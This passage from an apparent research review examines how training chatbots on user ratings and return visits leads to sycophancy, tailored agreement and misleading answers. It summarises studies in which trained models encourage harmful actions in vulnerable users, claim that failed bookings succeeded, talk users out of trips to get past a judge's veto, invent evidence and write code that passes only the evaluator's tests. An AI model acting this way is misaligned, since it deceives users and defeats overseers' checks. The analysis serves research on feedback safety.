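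The evidence on dependence is less clear. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) reports an 18% rise in withdrawal-related dependence among its active users. It reports no such rise in the comparison group, but that group had an 18% rise on a different measure, the sense of having failed to cut down. These results are weak evidence that active use increased dependence, because the two groups rose on different measures and both increases were close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

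*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) found that participants who trusted the chatbot more were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study. Those who saw it as a friend were also more dependent, though the association was weaker. The researchers measured trust and dependence at the same time and did not assign anyone to trust the chatbot, so trust may increase dependence, the reverse may be true, or some people may be inclined to both.

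### Return visits as a reward

If wanting can grow while liking fades, then ratings and return visits will reward different things. A user's ratings could stop rising while the user keeps coming back. Kirk and colleagues could not observe this because they paid people to return, so the link from wanting to returning is an inference, though a natural one.

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters and virtual friends, documented an early attempt to optimise for this kind of behaviour. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models to predict what a user would do after each reply. The chatbot then drafted four replies to every message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. The chatbot itself was never retrained on the scores. In a thirty-day trial, the researchers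 compared three reward models with a group that had none:

| The reward model predicted that the user would | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a replacement reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so +30.3% means about 30% more returning users than in the comparison group. Irvine and colleagues measured retention, but they trained the reward models on behaviour within a conversation. The model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. Star ratings were even less useful. The maximum of four stars already made up 84% of them, and in a separate test, a reward model trained to predict four-star replies had no clear effect on conversation length.

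The retention advantage widened over the thirty days, while the engagingness advantage in the UK trial shrank over four weeks. The retention advantage would widen even if better replies made only slightly fewer people quit each day, because the difference compounds, so the contrast need not reflect a difference between wanting and liking. Avoiding replies that users want to replace also seems more like removing an annoyance than building a bond. The preprint reads like a draft, with several results still marked "X".

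Larger companies have since described using return visits to choose between versions of a model. Nie and colleagues optimised Meta's character chatbots one reply at a time, then tested each new version on randomly chosen users for seven days. The two main measures were how regularly and how much people used the characters during that week. Seven of the eight versions tested after launch improved both, raising regularity by up to 8.8% and amount of use by up to 19.4%. A week is a short time for novelty to wear off. At the rates Kirk and colleagues observed, an 11-point advantage would shrink by only about a point and a half over five weekday sessions.

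The user trial behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update looked at return visits as well as approval. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the rate of daily or weekly return visits had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025, and that users were more likely to come back each day to the version they liked best. Ratings and return visits agreed in this trial, as one would expect early on, when liking and wanting are both high.

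Ratings can also conflict with continued use. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a model trained on heart-emoji reactions became bubblier and earned more hearts from real users. The most heavily optimised version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, which a company seeking engagement would not want.

OpenAI's responses to the episode could reduce the problem or make it worse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when it used feedback. If that means asking people after a month how satisfied they are, the UK trial suggests it would reduce the first-session bias towards friendliness. If it means counting who still uses ChatGPT after a month, it could reward wanting, because replies that formed a habit would get credit for the later use. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent in the product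 but says the company looks at whether people return "daily, weekly, or monthly". It treats returning as a sign of usefulness, which it often is. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

In all these accounts, companies use return visits to help judge a finished version. No company describes using them directly as the reward in training a chat model. Choosing among versions (the outer loop described earlier) is weaker optimisation than training on return visits directly, because a company tests only a handful of candidates at a time.

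### Where the trials stop short

Payment is probably the biggest difference between the UK participants and ordinary users. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week, and 91% of those who began talking with the model finished the month. This high retention stops dropouts from distorting the averages, but it also means that bored participants kept rating the model when many would have stopped using it in real life. Engagingness ratings could decline much less among people who choose to stay.

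The amount of contact was also modest. Ten minutes a day adds up to a little over three hours in a month, less than some people spend with a chatbot in a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused some of that, or unhappy people may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, we can learn little from averages of light use by a cross-section of adults about the heaviest users, who also supply a disproportionate share of any feedback that a product collects per message.

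A more basic limitation is that the steered model was as chatty in week four as on the first day, whether or not the participant had tired of it. A model trained on ratings over a month could learn to do better, for instance by starting formal and growing warmer, or by becoming less chatty with people who seemed bored. The trial shows that constant friendliness is a poor way to raise later ratings, but it doesn't rule out a good way, and training with long credit would search for one.

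After six months, the employee with the tax question no longer looks things up. Of the changes in her, this one matters most for accuracy, and none of these trials tested for it. Stable helpfulness ratings might mean that participants judged every answer as carefully in week four as in week one, or equally that they had stopped checking and nothing had gone visibly wrong. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to slip wrong answers into the conversations early and late in the month and see whether participants who had grown used to the model caught fewer of them.

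## Checking for replies tailored to the person who rates

Tailored influence can work in far less than a month. In the tax example, a single compliment won over a new user but had no effect on a stranger. If separate raters protect against any kind of influence, they should protect against this kind.

### What a stranger withholds

A model can only tailor a reply to its judge if it has information about the judge or the judge has a stake in what the reply says. Usually both are true. The new user gave the model information when she wrote that she had never needed an accountant. She also had a stake in the reply, because the deduction would save her money and she would like to be the kind of person who spots what accountants miss. A contractor who reads the transcript next week has given the model no information and wouldn't save any money from the deduction.

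A model can know a lot about a person who has little stake in its replies, and the reverse is also possible. A paid worker who chats with a model all day reveals plenty about herself, but she may not care whether it agrees with her. A compliment such as "what a brilliant idea" requires almost no knowledge of the person. A model can give it to anyone who describes an idea, and it works because the idea is theirs.

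Separate raters still sometimes reward agreement. Suppose a user writes that landlords are parasites and asks what the model thinks. A rater who feels the same way may well prefer a reply that agrees, but she would mark down a reply that agreed with a user who admired landlords. Training on separate raters' judgments therefore pushes the model towards opinions common among raters, while training on users' ratings pushes it to repeat each user's opinion back to them. A separate rater rewards this repetition only if she thinks assistants should agree with people, or if she has been told to pick the reply the user would have liked. Such instructions remove some of the protection that separation provides. InstructGPT's contractors were partly in this position, because they had to infer what each prompt's writer wanted.

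Models agree more when told who is asking. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models from several companies short messages designed to get them to endorse a false, disputed or distorted claim. The researchers counted *inappropriate agreement*, meaning that the model endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the supposed speaker directly before the message raised the rate by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of a different person made little difference. The speakers were synthetic and nobody rated the replies, so the experiment shows that models tailor their agreement, but not that tailoring leads to higher ratings.

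### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when training does reward tailoring. They used one language model to write about 128,000 opening situations, each with a user who wanted help or advice. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these situations. It replied, and another language model played the user and reacted. The researchers labelled the best-received conversations thumbs up and the worst-received thumbs down. They then trained the model on those labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely without needing to compare two replies to the same prompt. They repeated the cycle with the updated model until ratings stopped rising.

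The method relied on random variation in the model's replies, with no special way of searching for manipulative ones, and harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user strongly wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing | Encourage it, sometimes with advice on how |
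| Political questions | The user's question gives away an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user goes ahead |
| Booking assistance | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim success, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had failed |

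Only therapy talk and political questions are clear cases of tailoring. In both, the model told users what they wanted to hear, in words that would appall many other people. Williams and colleagues think any outside judge would see that a developer shouldn't reward the reply in their therapy example, whatever the user thought of it.

Booking assistance is different. The user can't see the tool's error message, and neither could a stranger given the same transcript, so swapping the user for the stranger would achieve nothing. The developer would have to show the rater the tool's log. (Errors that fool any reader are the subject of the next section.)

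Action advice is closer to influence through a relationship, though it lasts only two turns. The model's first reply affects what the user does, and the user then rates the rest of the conversation in a better mood. The user's mood improves because the simulation makes the harmful action turn out pleasantly. Williams and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, but some real users would presumably enjoy a harmful action, such as smoking their first cigarette.

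None of these conversations lasted longer than two turns, and the trials of longer horizons described earlier were inconclusive. The study therefore provides evidence about tailoring but very little about long acquaintance.

### Two users in a hundred

Most people who tell a chatbot therapist about an urge to relapse would not reward it for encouraging them to give in. So in a further experiment, Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who approved of harmful encouragement, and the rest, who did not. The users' background descriptions implied that gameable users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

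Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell. The model didn't need a description that called the user gullible, because it could tell the groups apart by other differences in their backgrounds.

A little arithmetic, with invented numbers, explains why rarity protects so poorly. Suppose that encouragement raises the chance of a thumbs up by 50 percentage points with a gameable user and lowers it by 50 points with anyone else. A model that encouraged everybody would lose heavily:

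0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.48 per conversation

A model that encouraged only the gameable users would raise its average rating by only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, which a developer might not notice. But the gain is the full 0.5 in the conversations where the cue appears, and those are the ones in which training changes the model's behaviour.

If strangers rate the transcripts instead, and 2% of them are just as gameable, the model cannot predict which transcripts those 2% will rate. Whenever it encourages a user, any rater in the pool could get the transcript, so it loses 0.48 on average. This is why Williams and colleagues think annotators who take no part in the conversation are harder to game than users.

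Testers can also miss the behaviour if they rely on averages. Williams and colleagues ran published tests of sycophancy and toxicity on their trained models and often found no change, even when every user in training had been gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, they found no difference from the original model. The tests use general-purpose prompts, which lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. A developer would do better to read the model's replies to the kinds of conversation it trained on, especially those with unusually vulnerable people. An outside organisation usually can't do this because it doesn't have those conversations.

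Asking the model to reason before it answers did not reliably expose the behaviour either. When the researchers gave a trained model a private scratchpad, it usually justified the harmful encouragement as being for the user's own good. They had not trained it on such reasoning, so the justifications seem to be a by-product of training. The researchers don't treat the scratchpads as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

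It is unclear how far these results apply to real people, because a language model following the researchers' instructions decided what gameable users would approve of. The researchers argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would give approval in the same way. The result is convincing as a demonstration of what training can do, but it doesn't show how large that minority is or how easy those users would be to identify in ordinary conversation. Real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also less predictable than simulated users' ratings, which would make the pattern harder to learn from a few examples.

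### Giving an outside judge a veto

Users' ratings are cheap and plentiful, so a developer may want to keep them and bring in an outside judge only to catch the bad cases. Williams and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, as the judge. The model read each conversation and could remove it from the training data regardless of the user's rating.

They built four versions of the veto:

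- a plain instruction to identify harmful behaviour;
- a longer set of written principles to judge by;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with anything above 2 removed;
- the plain instruction again, but with vetoed replies added to the training data as examples to avoid.

The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and features that helped separately did not always help together. In booking assistance, a veto stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather at the destination. The judge did not veto this, and a human reviewer might not either, since a travel assistant might reasonably ask about the weather.

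The therapy and political results are more surprising because the judge recognised most of the harmful replies there, yet training still produced them. The model apparently learned from borderline replies that had passed the veto, then gave more harmful replies of the same kind. In action advice, as in booking, the judge missed much of the harmful behaviour.

A veto is a weaker safeguard than a separate rater who supplies the whole reward. After the judge vetoes the worst replies, the user's ratings still determine which of the others training reinforces, so training favours the most ingratiating reply that the judge allows. If the reward came only from the outside judge, pleasing the user would add nothing to it. None of the four versions replaced user feedback in this way, so their mixed results are evidence only about adding an outside judge to it. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini might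 also have done better. But an AI judge may itself favour agreement, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when they trained a model on certain AI-written grading rubrics.

The researchers also tried mixing ordinary safety data into each round of training, including some comparisons made by Anthropic's paid workers. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, it did little to stop the harmful replies in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests. A developer who relied on those scores would have concluded the problem was under control.

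### What real users approve of

Real users' thumbs do seem to favour some replies that could harm them. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, had pressed thumbs up or thumbs down. They used a language model to look for three kinds of *disempowerment potential*:

- the assistant could distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory;
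- the user could hand over a moral judgement, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict;
- the user could hand over a personal decision or action, for example by sending a breakup message that the assistant wrote.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of these kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The researchers considered adjusting for topic, but the pattern was consistent across topics.

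They also looked for conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened already. Users who had apparently come to believe something false were more approving than average, while those who had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values were much less approving. The method partly explains that drop, because the classifier counted regret as one sign of such harm, and someone who writes "it wasn't me" about a message she has just sent is unlikely to press thumbs up. Still, the difference fits the earlier point about delayed discovery, since users can withdraw their approval only once they know something has gone wrong, and those who hold a false belief don't know yet.

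Much of this looks like tailored influence. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, the assistant most often distorted reality by validating what the user already believed, and much less often by inventing things. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it. A stranger reading the conversation would not share the user's wish to have a belief confirmed, such as the belief that the neighbours are spies.

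But we can't tell from the thumbs ratings how much of the approval came from tailoring. Many of the most serious conversations ran to dozens of exchanges, and some of the users addressed the assistant as a partner or a master. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether a user was already attached to the assistant when the conversation began. They also had no alternative replies to compare, and a user who rated a validating conversation highly might have rated a more careful one even higher.

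The researchers also tested a *preference model* (Anthropic's term for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and the researchers kept the 360 that most reliably produced one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers used *best-of-N sampling*, which means drawing N of the replies and keeping the one that the preference model scores highest. As N grows, the preference model has more influence over the result, much as it would with more training. Disempowering replies should therefore have become more common if the preference model favoured them, or rarer if it disfavoured them, but their frequency changed little.

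The two results don't show that users reward disempowering replies and more detached judges don't, because they come from different kinds of data. The thumbs ratings covered whole conversations that real people had chosen to rate, and the researchers compared one conversation with another. The preference model scored single replies to invented prompts, and the researchers compared replies to the same prompt. The preference model had also been trained to favor honesty and harmlessness, which users aren't asked to consider when they rate, so any difference could come from the instructions and not from who was judging. The AI grader that identified disempowering replies also sometimes gave different labels to replies that hardly differed, which would hide a small preference in either direction.

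The preference model shows that a reward model trained to be honest and harmless can score disempowering replies about the same as other replies. A developer who used it in place of users' thumbs ratings would remove an incentive for disempowering replies but add little incentive against them.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update is the best-known case of a major assistant being trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly in its reward. The model became sycophantic, but OpenAI made other changes at the same time, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed or whether the model would have become sycophantic without them.

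It is also unclear how much of the sycophancy was tailored. Williams and colleagues' models had to recognise particular users, but an assistant that praises every business plan can please the people who wrote them without knowing much about each person. Separate raters could still help against such praise because the plan isn't theirs, but the assistant's lack of knowledge about the raters would make no difference. A rater who simply likes an upbeat tone would still let the praise through.

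When OpenAI decided to release the model, it sided with trial users who liked it over some expert testers who were uneasy about it. The two groups had a similar difference in stake. The testers were presumably talking to the model themselves, so they weren't strictly separate raters, but they were doing a job and had less reason than ordinary users to enjoy being told they were right. One episode doesn't establish that detached judges are better at noticing flattery, but it gives developers a good reason to look into this kind of disagreement before release.

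### Three collections of human choices

Do people who rate their own conversations reward agreement more than other judges do? Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of human choices between replies, using three public datasets. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to an open website vote between two replies, usually from different models. HH-RLHF contains the choices that Anthropic's paid workers made in the project by Bai and colleagues. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) is the source of Community Alignment, in which 3,603 people hired in five countries chose among four replies at a time.

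Bhattacharjee and colleagues took up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user had made some claim. An AI grader decided whether the claim was valid and scored each reply from 0, for a strong challenge to the claim, to 6, for explicit validation. They then calculated a margin:

margin = P(chosen reply is more agreeable) − P(chosen reply is less agreeable)

A positive margin means that people tended to choose the more agreeable reply. That isn't necessarily a fault, because if the user is right, the more agreeable reply is probably the better one.

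| | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompts | Website visitors | Paid workers | Paid annotators, except for some opening prompts |
| Who chose the reply | The same visitors | The same workers | The annotators |
| Replies equally agreeable | 51.8% | 39.6% | 69.8% |
| Margin, all claims | +8.6% | +10.6% | +1.5% |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.2% | +14.5% | +4.1% |
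| Margin, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +19.6% | +14.7% | +3.3% |
| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4% | +3.4% | −2.3% |

The margins are small overall. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, they shrank to about 2% in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF and 0.1% in Community Alignment. People often chose agreement where it was right, which is some evidence against the idea that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people always prefer flattery.

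The last row of the table, on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, is the one that matters for tailoring. Such a claim might be someone's insistence that a friend deserved a cruel message. Chatbot Arena's visitors leaned strongly towards the reply that took their side. Anthropic's paid workers leaned only slightly that way, and Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly the other way. This looks like what one would expect if people who bring their own problems reward agreement and more detached people don't.

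### None of the raters were strangers

However, all three groups mostly rated conversations they were taking part in. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the HH-RLHF workers as choosing "as if they had written the requests", but Bai and colleagues, describing the procedure, say that the workers did write them. In Community Alignment, researchers supplied some of the opening prompts, and the annotators wrote the rest and every later message, in conversations of two to four turns.

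So the spread from +23.4% to −2.3% can't show what separation removes. It might reflect a lower stake. A worker paid by the hour has to think of something to say, and she may not be living through the moral dilemma she types in. The model could still read her messages, so it had most of what it would need to tailor a reply.

Several other differences could produce the same spread. For each opening prompt, Zhang and colleagues had a model write three replies together to represent diverse values, then added an ordinary reply from Meta's Llama. Four such replies may differ over religion or family duty but agree equally with the user, and nearly 70% of the comparisons in Community Alignment were ties on agreeableness. But the ties explain only part of the low overall margin. When they are excluded, the chosen reply was the more agreeable one about 52% of the time in Community Alignment, compared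 with 59% in both other datasets.

Language seems to matter little. About two-thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment aren't in English, but the overall margin was still only +0.7% in an English-only subset. Nationality might matter more. Annotators in the United States favored agreement with invalid factual claims by a margin of +10.1%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that each project's purpose also changed how people judged. A visitor to Chatbot Arena may pick whatever she likes, while someone working on a project about values may think harder about what a good reply would be.

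The figures for individual kinds of claim also need wide error bars. The researchers reported a margin whenever they had more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, chance alone could move a margin by about 14 points in either direction. If the groups for invalid moral claims were near that size, +3.4% and −2.3% would be indistinguishable, though +23.4% would still be clearly above zero. The grading adds more uncertainty, because when three AI graders judged which of two replies was more validating, or called a tie, any two of them agreed only 54% to 61% of the time. All three found positive overall margins in every dataset, which is more reassuring about the overall result than about any single row.

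A comparison within Chatbot Arena bears more directly on tailoring, because the website and its procedure stay the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how open each user seemed to disagreement. When users made invalid claims but seemed very open to correction, the margin was −3.5%, so they slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. When users made contested claims and seemed closed to disagreement, the margin was +18.8%. The claims differ as well as the users, so openness may not explain the whole gap. But if people signal in their messages whether they want correction, a model trained on their votes could learn to correct those who ask for it and humour the rest. Williams and colleagues produced this kind of targeting with simulated users, and it would not be visible in the average margin.

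The supplied opening prompts in Community Alignment come closest to a test of whether annotators favour agreement because they have a stake in the claim. The same annotator chooses between replies to a supplied prompt in one conversation and replies to her own prompt in another. If she favours agreement more when the claim is hers, her stake in it is a likely reason. The prompts would have to cover similar topics, since people may write about more personal matters than researchers do. Only the opening turns would be useful, because from the second turn she is the one talking to the model in both conversations.

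Bai and colleagues report an older comparison, in which Anthropic's researchers checked some of the choices made by the workers who had held the conversations. The researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, when guessing between two replies would give 50%. The workers may have chosen replies that appealed to them but not to the researchers. But people also differ in taste, and many pairs of replies are nearly equal in quality. To find out whether tailoring was responsible, one would have to count how often, when the two disagreed, the worker had picked the reply that took her side.

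## Checking for persuasion within a single transcript, and reducing it

A persuasive error does not have to be tailored to its reader to work. A separate rater reads everything the user read, so the persuasive error in the worked example gained half a point whoever did the rating.

### How a reply can look better than it is

Checking a reply takes time and knowledge, so raters rely on signs that usually go with quality. Training can teach a model to produce those signs even in replies that aren't good.

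Confidence is the cheapest sign to produce, as the wrong tax answer showed. A rater may also take an honest caveat for ignorance.

A model can easily make its answers longer and more polished. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and found that GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge, favoured the longer ones. They concluded that AI judges prefer longer arguments even when they are worse. Developers now use AI judges for a good deal of rating, so this preference matters even where no person is involved.

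Selective truth is harder to catch because every sentence can pass a fact-check. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, call it *paltering*; their example is an assistant that praises a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risk. A rater who checks the claims one at a time will miss the omission unless she already knows about the risk. Omission can also mislead judges who can ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

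Lastly, some errors are too hard for the rater to find, even though nothing hides them. A program may work on every input she thinks of trying but fail on others. A legal argument may cite a real case that a later court overturned.

### When a stranger is easier to mislead than the user

Suppose the employee asks which box on her payslip shows her pension contributions, and the assistant names a box that her payslip doesn't have. She is holding the payslip, so she sees the mistake at once, but the stranger has only the transcript and sees a quick, clear answer. Many questions to assistants are like this, because people ask about their own code, symptoms or emails from their landlord, and they know facts about them that never enter the transcript.

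The user also meets the consequences, which the stranger never hears about.

However, the developer can choose the rater and give her what she needs to check the answer. To check tax answers, for example, it can hire an accountant, give her an hour and the tax code, and show her the log of any tool the model used. It can't do that for users, who also have a stake in the answer, which makes tailored flattery work on them. So separating raters from users can reduce persuasion by content, but it increases it when an informed user is replaced by a hurried rater who has only the transcript.

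Being able to ask follow-up questions may not give the user a further advantage over a separate rater, who can only read. Khan and colleagues tested something close to this. Their judges answered questions about short stories they hadn't read. Two copies of a language model, both with access to the story, argued for different answers over three rounds and could support their arguments with quotations that a program checked against the text. In the *static* version, a person read the finished debate and chose an answer. In the *interactive* version, the judge could ask questions or make comments after each round. Judges were equally accurate in both versions, which surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about.

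In a debate, though, the opponent already raises many of the objections that a judge would, and a user talking to one assistant doesn't have that help. Khan and colleagues tested this case with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and somebody questions it. In the static form, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and a person read the exchange. In the interactive form, the person asked them. Judges did worse in both forms than they did with a debate. When they chose the wrong answer, it was most often because nobody had got the crucial quotation out of an advocate for that answer, which suggests that asking questions helps only if the user knows what to ask.

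None of these judges knew the story or had a stake in it, so the experiment shows that being able to ask questions adds little by itself. It doesn't test what a user gains from knowing her own affairs.

### Training on approval made wrong answers more convincing

The classic experiment on this route is two years old, and its models are older. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval would teach a model to be right or to seem right. The researchers used standard methods and did not tell the models to deceive. Separate raters evaluated the outputs.

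In the reading task, the model received a passage, a question and two possible answers, and wrote an argument for the answer it chose. Thirty-five people recruited online, who mostly described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a solution to an algorithmic problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write their own tests and run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

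The researchers trained the reading model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, in two ways: once with a reward model trained on people's judgements on the same kind of reading question, and once with a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too little human data to train a reward model, so they imitated a human evaluator. A pilot study had shown that people tried only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available.

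| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before → after training | All mistaken verdicts, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements on the same task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The middle column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares two wrong answers to the same question. Evaluators' overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

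In the first row, training raised mistaken verdicts by nearly 16 points but approval by only 6. Extra approvals of wrong answers can't account for all of those mistakes, so evaluators must also have rejected more of the right answers.

The second row is especially relevant to separating raters from users. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on their own conversations, and a model trained on their votes became better at misleading people who had not taken part in any conversation.

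Evaluators spent at least as long checking the trained models' work as the untrained models'. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Their comments and the outputs show some of what had changed. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself, for example by first defending answer A and then B. After training, it argued consistently for one answer, picked fragments of the passage that supported it and invented more believable evidence. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions. This code was harder to read, so evaluators relied on their tests, and the wrong programs often passed them all. In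 one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first.

Training a current assistant on ratings might add less than 24 points, because the starting models in these experiments were weak. Part of the change was that the reading model learned to write a coherent argument, which any current model can do before this training. But a better starting model is little reassurance, because coherent wrong answers are exactly what misled the evaluators.

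The time limit is a stronger reason for caution. Evaluators had three minutes, but the average passage had about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people some fifteen minutes to read. They could only skim for support, and the study didn't test raters who had enough time. The result still matters because hurried ratings are common. Wen and colleagues point out that public feedback often comes from untrained, anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on it.

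### Claims that stop following the facts

*Machine Bullshit* offers newer evidence from a simpler setting. It uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without regard for its truth. The researchers studied shopping assistants trained for customer satisfaction at the end of the conversation. Only the assistant could see a table of each product's features. The researchers varied the table's entry for the cheapest product on the one feature the customer had asked for.

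When the table left that feature blank, the assistant claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. These figures are for Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. Liang and colleagues also posed each statement as a multiple-choice question and measured the probability the model gave it. They concluded that training had weakened the link between the facts and what the model told customers more than it had confused the model about the facts.

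As with the failed booking tool, a separate rater who read only the conversation would know no more than the customer. If she could also see the table, the trick would fail immediately.

A language model simulated the customers whose satisfaction drove the training, so the study doesn't show how strongly real shoppers would have rewarded the false claims. Still, real shoppers with no way to check seem very unlikely to have preferred hearing that the television might not have the feature.

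The same paper suggests that it would be difficult to train raters to spot empty or evasive writing instead of giving them the facts. When people labeled the four kinds of bullshit in the study (empty rhetoric, paltering, vague qualifiers and unverified claims), agreement between individuals was barely above chance, at 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Majority verdicts were more useful, and matched an AI grader's labels 70% to 90% of the time.

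### The number of claims matters more than their accuracy

Current models can persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), members of the public said how far they agreed with a British policy before and after discussing it by text with an AI model or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

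The models seem to have won largely through quantity. They wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than debaters who had since been coached. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

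The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

However, persuading a conversation partner differs from persuading a rater. A model can answer a partner's objections but not a rater's. The experiment also measured whether people changed their minds about policy, and a rater can think a reply is excellent without changing her mind about anything. Finally, the researchers told the models to persuade and gave them a strategy that earlier work had found effective, whereas a model trained on ratings would have to find such a strategy itself.

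After each conversation in the study, people scored their partner on several 0–100 scales, the closest thing the study has to ratings. Holding the AI to human length and speed lowered its scores for the strength of its arguments and for how much people felt they had learned by nearly 12 points each. Its scores for making people feel understood and for enjoyment fell by only 6 or 7. False claims were linked to the feeling of having learned a lot just as strongly as accurate ones. This suggests that a developer who asks raters how informative a reply is will reward volume, with little regard for accuracy. The evidence has gaps, since the limits changed speed as well as length, and the people giving these scores had taken part in the conversation, though someone who only reads the transcript sees the same volume.

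In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring for politics, but it helps developers little because they collect ratings within minutes.

### Answer keys and expert time

The most direct remedy is to reward correctness instead of the appearance of it. As a check, Wen and colleagues trained versions of their models on the true answers. These models did get better at the tasks, and when they were wrong they misled evaluators far less often. So wrong answers became persuasive because of the reward, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

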